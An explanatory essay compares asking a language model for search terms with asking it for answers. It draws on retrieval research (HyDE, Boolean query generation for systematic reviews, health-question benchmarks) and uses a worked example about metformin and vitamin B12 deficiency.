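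## Is it safer to ask a model for search terms than for an answer?

A user who asks a model only for search terms doesn't risk accepting its answer without checking it, but the terms it suggests still influence which pages the user finds.

In *Blue Links Matter*, Bergstrom and West argue that language models are generally the wrong tool for finding information, except when people know what they want but not what it is called. They vaguely remembered a mathematical idea from college that covers the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. When they described it to ChatGPT, it gave them the name "power mean", and they then easily found a detailed and trustworthy explanation online.

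### The case for search terms

Sources often use different words from the people looking for them. As the librarian rhedreen points out in *More GPT thoughts*, a search has to use the language of the answer. Biology students, for example, find more scientific articles if they search for an organism's Latin name. A model's answer can show searchers which words to use, even if the answer is wrong.

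The choice of search terms can make a large difference to what a search finds. DeMars and Perruso (2022), in *MeSH and text-word search strategies*, collected 1,521 relevant works on the psychosocial side of type 1 diabetes in children and adolescents. Searching with ordinary words found 54% of them, while searching with MeSH terms, the standard subject headings for medical papers, found 75%, about 320 more works.

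A bad search term is also easier to notice than a bad answer. A false answer reads as well as a true one, but a meaningless term usually returns nothing or clearly unrelated pages, so the user tries again.

A user who asks for search terms also ends up relying on a text that someone is responsible for. In *Searching* (2025), the physician Steve Schenkel summarises the researcher O. Sundin's argument that people used to search for documents, which they could judge by their authors and publishers, but now expect an answer, often with little evidence to support it. A page from a drug regulator can be wrong too, but it has a date and a publisher that can correct it.

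*Using LLMs for web search*, by the programmer Ankur Sethi, describes a looser version of this advice. When Sethi doesn't know which keywords to use, he has Claude search the web and write a report. He skims the report for its structure, opens all the links, then closes the report because he finds it often misrepresents its sources. This saves time, but it leaves the choice of pages to the model. Sethi would like to edit the search terms before the model starts searching.

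### Tingling feet after years on metformin

Suppose a man has taken metformin for type 2 diabetes for eight years and his feet have started to tingle. He searches for "tingling feet diabetes" and finds accurate pages about nerve damage from high blood sugar. Diabetes may well be the cause, but metformin can also lower vitamin B12, and a lack of B12 damages nerves too.

He could instead ask a model for the terms doctors and drug regulators use for this problem in someone who takes metformin, covering several possible causes without explaining them. The model's list might include "paraesthesia", "peripheral neuropathy", "diabetic neuropathy" and "metformin vitamin B12 deficiency". A search for the B12 term leads to a June 2022 safety notice from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA lists low B12 as a common side effect of metformin, especially at high doses or after long treatment,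 and advises doctors to test patients who have symptoms of deficiency. It also tells patients not to stop taking metformin without talking to their doctor. The man can show his doctor the notice and ask for a blood test.

If the model invented a term such as "metformin foot syndrome", a search for the exact phrase would find nothing and he would lose a minute. If it suggested "lactic acidosis", a rare and dangerous complication of metformin, he would find real pages, but the symptoms listed there wouldn't match his.

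A leading term is more dangerous because the results look right. If the model suggested only "diabetic neuropathy treatment", he would read accurate pages about blood sugar and pain relief that might never mention B12, and he could conclude that diabetes must be the cause. A search for "reasons to stop metformin" could be worse, since it would favour pages that encourage him to give up a drug he needs.

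The useful search term in this example, "metformin vitamin B12 deficiency", more or less gives him an answer too. The link is well documented, so a leading model would probably have mentioned it if he had asked directly about his feet. The search mainly gives him the regulator's exact advice and a document to show his doctor.

### When the advantage reverses

A simple formula makes the comparison clearer. Let w be the chance that a model's answer is wrong, and b the chance that the user believes a wrong answer. Then

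chance of a false belief from asking for an answer = w × b

A search can end in more ways. Let g be the chance that the terms lead to suitable pages and l the chance that they lead to one-sided ones. The remaining searches fail visibly and leave the user with no new belief. Let e be the chance of ending up with a false belief after finding suitable pages, since the user may misread them or pick a bad one, and d the same chance for one-sided pages. Then

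chance of a false belief from searching = g × e + l × d

All the numbers in the table are made up for illustration. In every row, the user believes 80% of wrong answers. Of the searches, 80% lead to suitable pages, 5% lead to one-sided pages and 15% fail. One-sided pages mislead the user 60% of the time.

| Case | Wrong answers (w) | False belief from an answer | Misled by suitable pages (e) | False belief from a search |
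| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average model, careful reader | 20% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
| Strong model, careful reader | 5% | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| Average model, careless reader | 20% | 16% | 30% | 27% |
| Advice changed after the model's training | 40% | 32% | 10% | 11% |

For the careful reader, the two methods are equally risky when the model answers wrongly about 14% of the time (0.11 ÷ 0.8). If the model is wrong less often than that, asking for an answer is safer. The argument for search terms gets weaker as models improve, except on questions they still often get wrong.

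Real readers may be closer to the careless one. In Bink and colleagues' trial, about a third of people given an ordinary page of search results got a medical question wrong, though the researchers had chosen difficult questions. But b can be close to 100%, as it was for the car buyers who received a wrong figure from GPT-3.5.

The formula leaves out the harm of finding nothing. A patient who fails to find a drug warning may be no better off than one a model has wrongly reassured. The formula also treats w and l as independent, when they probably rise together. For example, a model that hasn't learned the link between metformin and B12 can't mention it in an answer or suggest it as a search term.

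### Searching with a passage that may be false

Some search systems already use a model's text to find documents without relying on its facts. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced a method called HyDE, short for "hypothetical document embeddings". It deals with a weakness of vector search, which is that a question may not look much like the document that answers it. HyDE works in four steps:

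1. A model writes a passage that answers the question, whether or not it knows the answer.
2. It repeats this to produce several passages, d₁ to d_N.
3. A second model, f, converts the passages and the question q into vectors, and the program averages them.
4. The program retrieves the real documents whose vectors are most similar to the average.

The average is

v = (f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)) / (N + 1)

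The search returns only real documents. Suppose the model writes that the fictional drug calovane is safe until the twentieth week of pregnancy, but the official leaflet advises against it throughout. A search using the false passage could still find the leaflet, because both texts are about calovane in pregnancy. The vectors for "safe" and "not safe" are similar, which is usually a weakness but helps here. Gao and colleagues expect converting the passage to a vector to filter out false details, because a vector can't preserve everything in a passage.

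The results are nDCG@10 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. On a set of web searches from 2019, HyDE raised the score of an ordinary vector search from 44.5 to 61.3, while a standard word-based search scored 50.6. On questions about COVID-19, HyDE raised the vector search from 27.3 to 59.3, slightly below the word-based search's 59.5. With a much smaller model writing the passages, HyDE scored only 48.9 on the 2019 searches.

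*AutoMIR* (2024) later adapted HyDE to medical documents. But the method may depend on the model's knowledge of the subject. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested model-written passages on three sets of claims that needed checking. On average, the passages improved retrieval only when the known evidence supported what the model had written, possibly because the models had seen the relevant facts in training. If so, HyDE would help least with new and obscure subjects, which are the ones users most need to search for. The same limit probably applies to search terms, since a model can't supply a subject's vocabulary without having learned something about the subject.

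### How good are the queries that models write?

The best measurements of model-written search terms come from systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a medical question. Specialist librarians can spend weeks on the query for one review. They write it in Boolean form, joining terms with AND, OR and NOT. A simple one for the metformin example would be

```
metformin
AND ("vitamin B12" OR cobalamin)
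AND (neuropathy OR paraesthesia OR tingling)
```

Each OR widens the search and each AND narrows it. Researchers score a query with two measures:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers

precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found

Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) tested this with an early version of ChatGPT on 72 reviews of diagnostic tests, in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*. Much the same team repeated the work with ten models in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025). The table gives each model's results with its highest-recall prompt, on almost the same set of reviews.

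| Who wrote the queries | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 2.1% | 84% |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 7.5% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o1, 2025 | 10.8% | 65% |

At these levels of precision, a reader would go through roughly 48 papers to find each relevant one with the experts' queries, but only about 9 with o1's. For a systematic review, o1's queries are still a poor choice because they missed about a third of the evidence. A patient or doctor who needs one good guideline might prefer the shorter list.

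A replication by Staudinger and colleagues, *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024), found much lower recall, at most 15% on the same reviews. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that this was mainly because the replication didn't check for broken queries. In their own version, a program rejected any query that had faulty syntax, found nothing or found more than a million papers, then asked the model again, up to 20 times. With one of the prompts, GPT-3.5's recall was 51%, compared with 14% in the replication. The program caught bad queries without knowing which papers were relevant, which supports the claim that many bad searches fail visibly.

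Other bad searches return a plausible list of papers, and a user who isn't an expert wouldn't notice what was missing. GPT-4 and some other models restricted their queries to papers that mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis", although the task was to find the original studies. Librarians at McGill University have seen chatbots require both "placebos" and "randomized controlled trials", which would exclude trials that compare two drugs without a placebo. McGill Library's *AI and Text Mining for Searching and Screening the Literature* therefore recommends chatbots for finding synonyms, but not for designing a whole search unless the user can review and correct it.

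Models also invent subject headings. In the 2023 study, the best prompt got about three MeSH terms per query from ChatGPT, and 55% of them did not exist. The share of invented headings was not strongly linked to how well a query worked. By Boolean logic, an invented heading joined by OR adds no results, while one joined by AND can remove them all. Invented headings are among the easier mistakes to catch because users can check the official list. Newer models may invent fewer headings. *A longitudinal study of subject headings created by generative AI models* (Neilson and Lê, 2026) describes a project that tests ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every two weeks, but the paper's summary gives no results yet.

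Asking for a search query in stages seems to help a great deal. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini identify the patients, treatment and outcome in a research question, turn them into concepts, list synonyms and spelling variants for each, and then combine them into a query. Average recall over 81 reviews was 87%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o when asked directly. The queries found every target paper for 62 of the reviews and none for 3. In one failure, a paper used the word "workers" where the query searched for "adults".

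The 87% figure is probably too optimistic for a real search. The program worked out each question from the title and abstract of the finished review, which nobody has at the start. Nasser and colleagues also left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 papers, and they didn't report precision, so the queries may have found many irrelevant papers too.

Newer models can also revise their search terms after seeing the results. In *Boolean queries are all you need?*, Clarke and Smucker (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a simple Boolean search engine and up to 100 steps per question. At each step it could run a new query, get the next result or read a full document. It stopped after judging 50 documents. For a question about the social issues in goth rock, it tried "goth rock" with words such as "political", then with "alienation" and "despair", and then added "post-punk".

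On 86 questions, this system had an nDCG@10 of 0.686 (on a scale from 0 to 1). An ordinary vector search scored 0.618, and a word-based search with model-written additions scored 0.358. The best system in the comparison, which had a model re-rank the results of many searches, scored 0.820. GPT-4o graded the documents that the original graders had not seen, and if those documents count as irrelevant, the 0.686 falls to 0.534. GPT-5.5 also read and ranked the documents, so the score reflects its reading as well as its search terms.

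These results partly answer the librarian Aaron Tay, who is sceptical of tools that only turn a question into a Boolean query. In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, he compares them to early cars that looked like carriages with a motor attached. The evidence suggests that he is right about a single query written without looking at the results, but that much of the benefit comes from revising the query. A person can do this too, by giving the model a few titles from a disappointing search and asking for better terms.

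### Can models beat search engines?

If a model answers more accurately than a search engine, asking it only for search terms could make users worse off. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for this objection. The study put 150 yes-or-no health questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and to seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. A program read the top 20 pages from each search and recorded whether each page answered yes, no or neither.

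The models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, while only 50% to 70% of the search results gave the right answer. Most of the other results gave no clear answer, and among those that did answer, 80% to 90% were right. This fits the idea that users can tend to see when a search has failed. But when Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated users who skipped pages without an answer, these users still did worse than the models.

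One simulated user accepted the first clear answer, after reading about two pages. Another took the majority of three answers, after reading about five. The extra reading did not reduce the number of wrong decisions. The search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong. In one set of questions, the share of correct results in the top ten was 60% overall but only 4% on those questions. There were only a handful of them, but the result suggests that a search may not correct a model's mistake if the mistake is also common on the web.

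The models were not reliably better, though. GPT-4 got only 68% right on one set of questions, even with a prompt that steered it towards reputable sources. It also suggested that evening primrose oil might help with eczema, which contradicts the medical evidence. When the researchers gave models three passages from Google, accuracy depended heavily on how many were correct, and the models hardly ever failed when all three were.

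The study doesn't test the proposal, because the search engines received the questions as written, without better terms from a model, and the simulated users did not favour official sites. Yes-or-no questions also need little specialist vocabulary. Still, today's models are much stronger than those in the study, so the objection is probably more serious now for common health questions.

### Readers, summaries and time

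Good search terms don't help people who misjudge what they find. In Mayerhofer and colleagues' experiment, people were right on 77% of tasks when they used only web search, 76% when they used only the chatbot, and 47% when they used both. They chose their own tools and tended to use both on the harder tasks, so the lower score doesn't show that combining the two does harm. But checking seemed to bring little benefit. Using any of four checking tactics, such as comparing sources, had almost no correlation with being right (0.03).

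Going straight to an official source may work better than judging a page of mixed search results. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group mostly used search engines or trusted sites. They named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did, but were no better at deciding what to do.

Terms from a model can also bias the search, as "diabetic neuropathy treatment" would for the man on metformin. He can reduce this risk by asking for terms that fit several explanations and by running one search with only his symptom and his drug. None of these studies measured how well these precautions work.

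Someone who takes a model's search terms to a search engine may also be shown a model's answer there. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave among the services that now offer AI answers. In December 2024, Bergstrom and West asked Google how many US presidents had graduated from the University of Washington. The summary at the top named Washington, Jefferson, Monroe and Tyler, three of whom died before the university existed. In another test, the summary wrongly credited Ed Sheeran with a song called "The Crow" when the title was in quotation marks, but gave the correct answer without them. Careful searchers often put exact phrases in quotation marks, which can trigger false summaries like this one.

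Users can avoid most of these summaries by searching PubMed or using the search box on a regulator's own site. Reading the pages also helps keep them available. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that publishers may stop producing good material if people get everything from models instead of visiting their sites.

Searching also takes longer. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, people using a search engine took about twice as long to choose a car as people using a model. A few extra minutes don't matter much for a question about a long-term drug. Someone with crushing chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of the body should call an ambulance before using either tool.

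### No direct trial

No trial seems to compare asking a model for search terms with asking it for an answer. Mayerhofer and colleagues came close without intending to, because their system turned key phrases in the chatbot's replies into links that started a web search. But they saw nobody use the chatbot to come up with search terms, and they call for research on whether doing so would help and how to encourage it.

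In *Exploring ChatGPT's Potential in Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Kamel, 2026), ten Canadian health librarians each wrote one search with ChatGPT and one without. Eight preferred to work without it. The librarians already knew the vocabulary and the databases, so they had the least to gain. The reported results cover their opinions rather than the quality of the searches.

A proper test would randomly assign people to receive an answer, an answer with citations, or only search terms, all from the same model. It would measure how many false beliefs people formed, how many questions they left unanswered, and how long they took.

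### Which questions suit each method

Asking for search terms makes most sense when the user can't name the problem, a trustworthy page probably exists, and a mistake would be harmful. Questions about drug doses, interactions and safety warnings meet these conditions, particularly if the advice may have changed since the model's training. The user must also be able to understand the page. A nurse or a patient who has lived with a condition for years may do this easily, while someone new to the condition may need a pharmacist or doctor to explain what the page means for them.

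Programmers can also ask a model for search terms when a setting might fail without an error message. The Requests library has no `retries` argument, but a programmer who learns the terms "transport adapter" and "Retry" can find the correct approach in the official documentation. For code that is safe to run and easy to test, asking the model for the code is faster.

A direct answer also suits stable, widely documented facts when little depends on them, since a strong model will usually be right and a search can also go wrong. For questions in between, a cited answer is a reasonable compromise if the user opens the source and looks for the sentence that supports the claim. If there isn't one, the page may still contain better terms for the next search.
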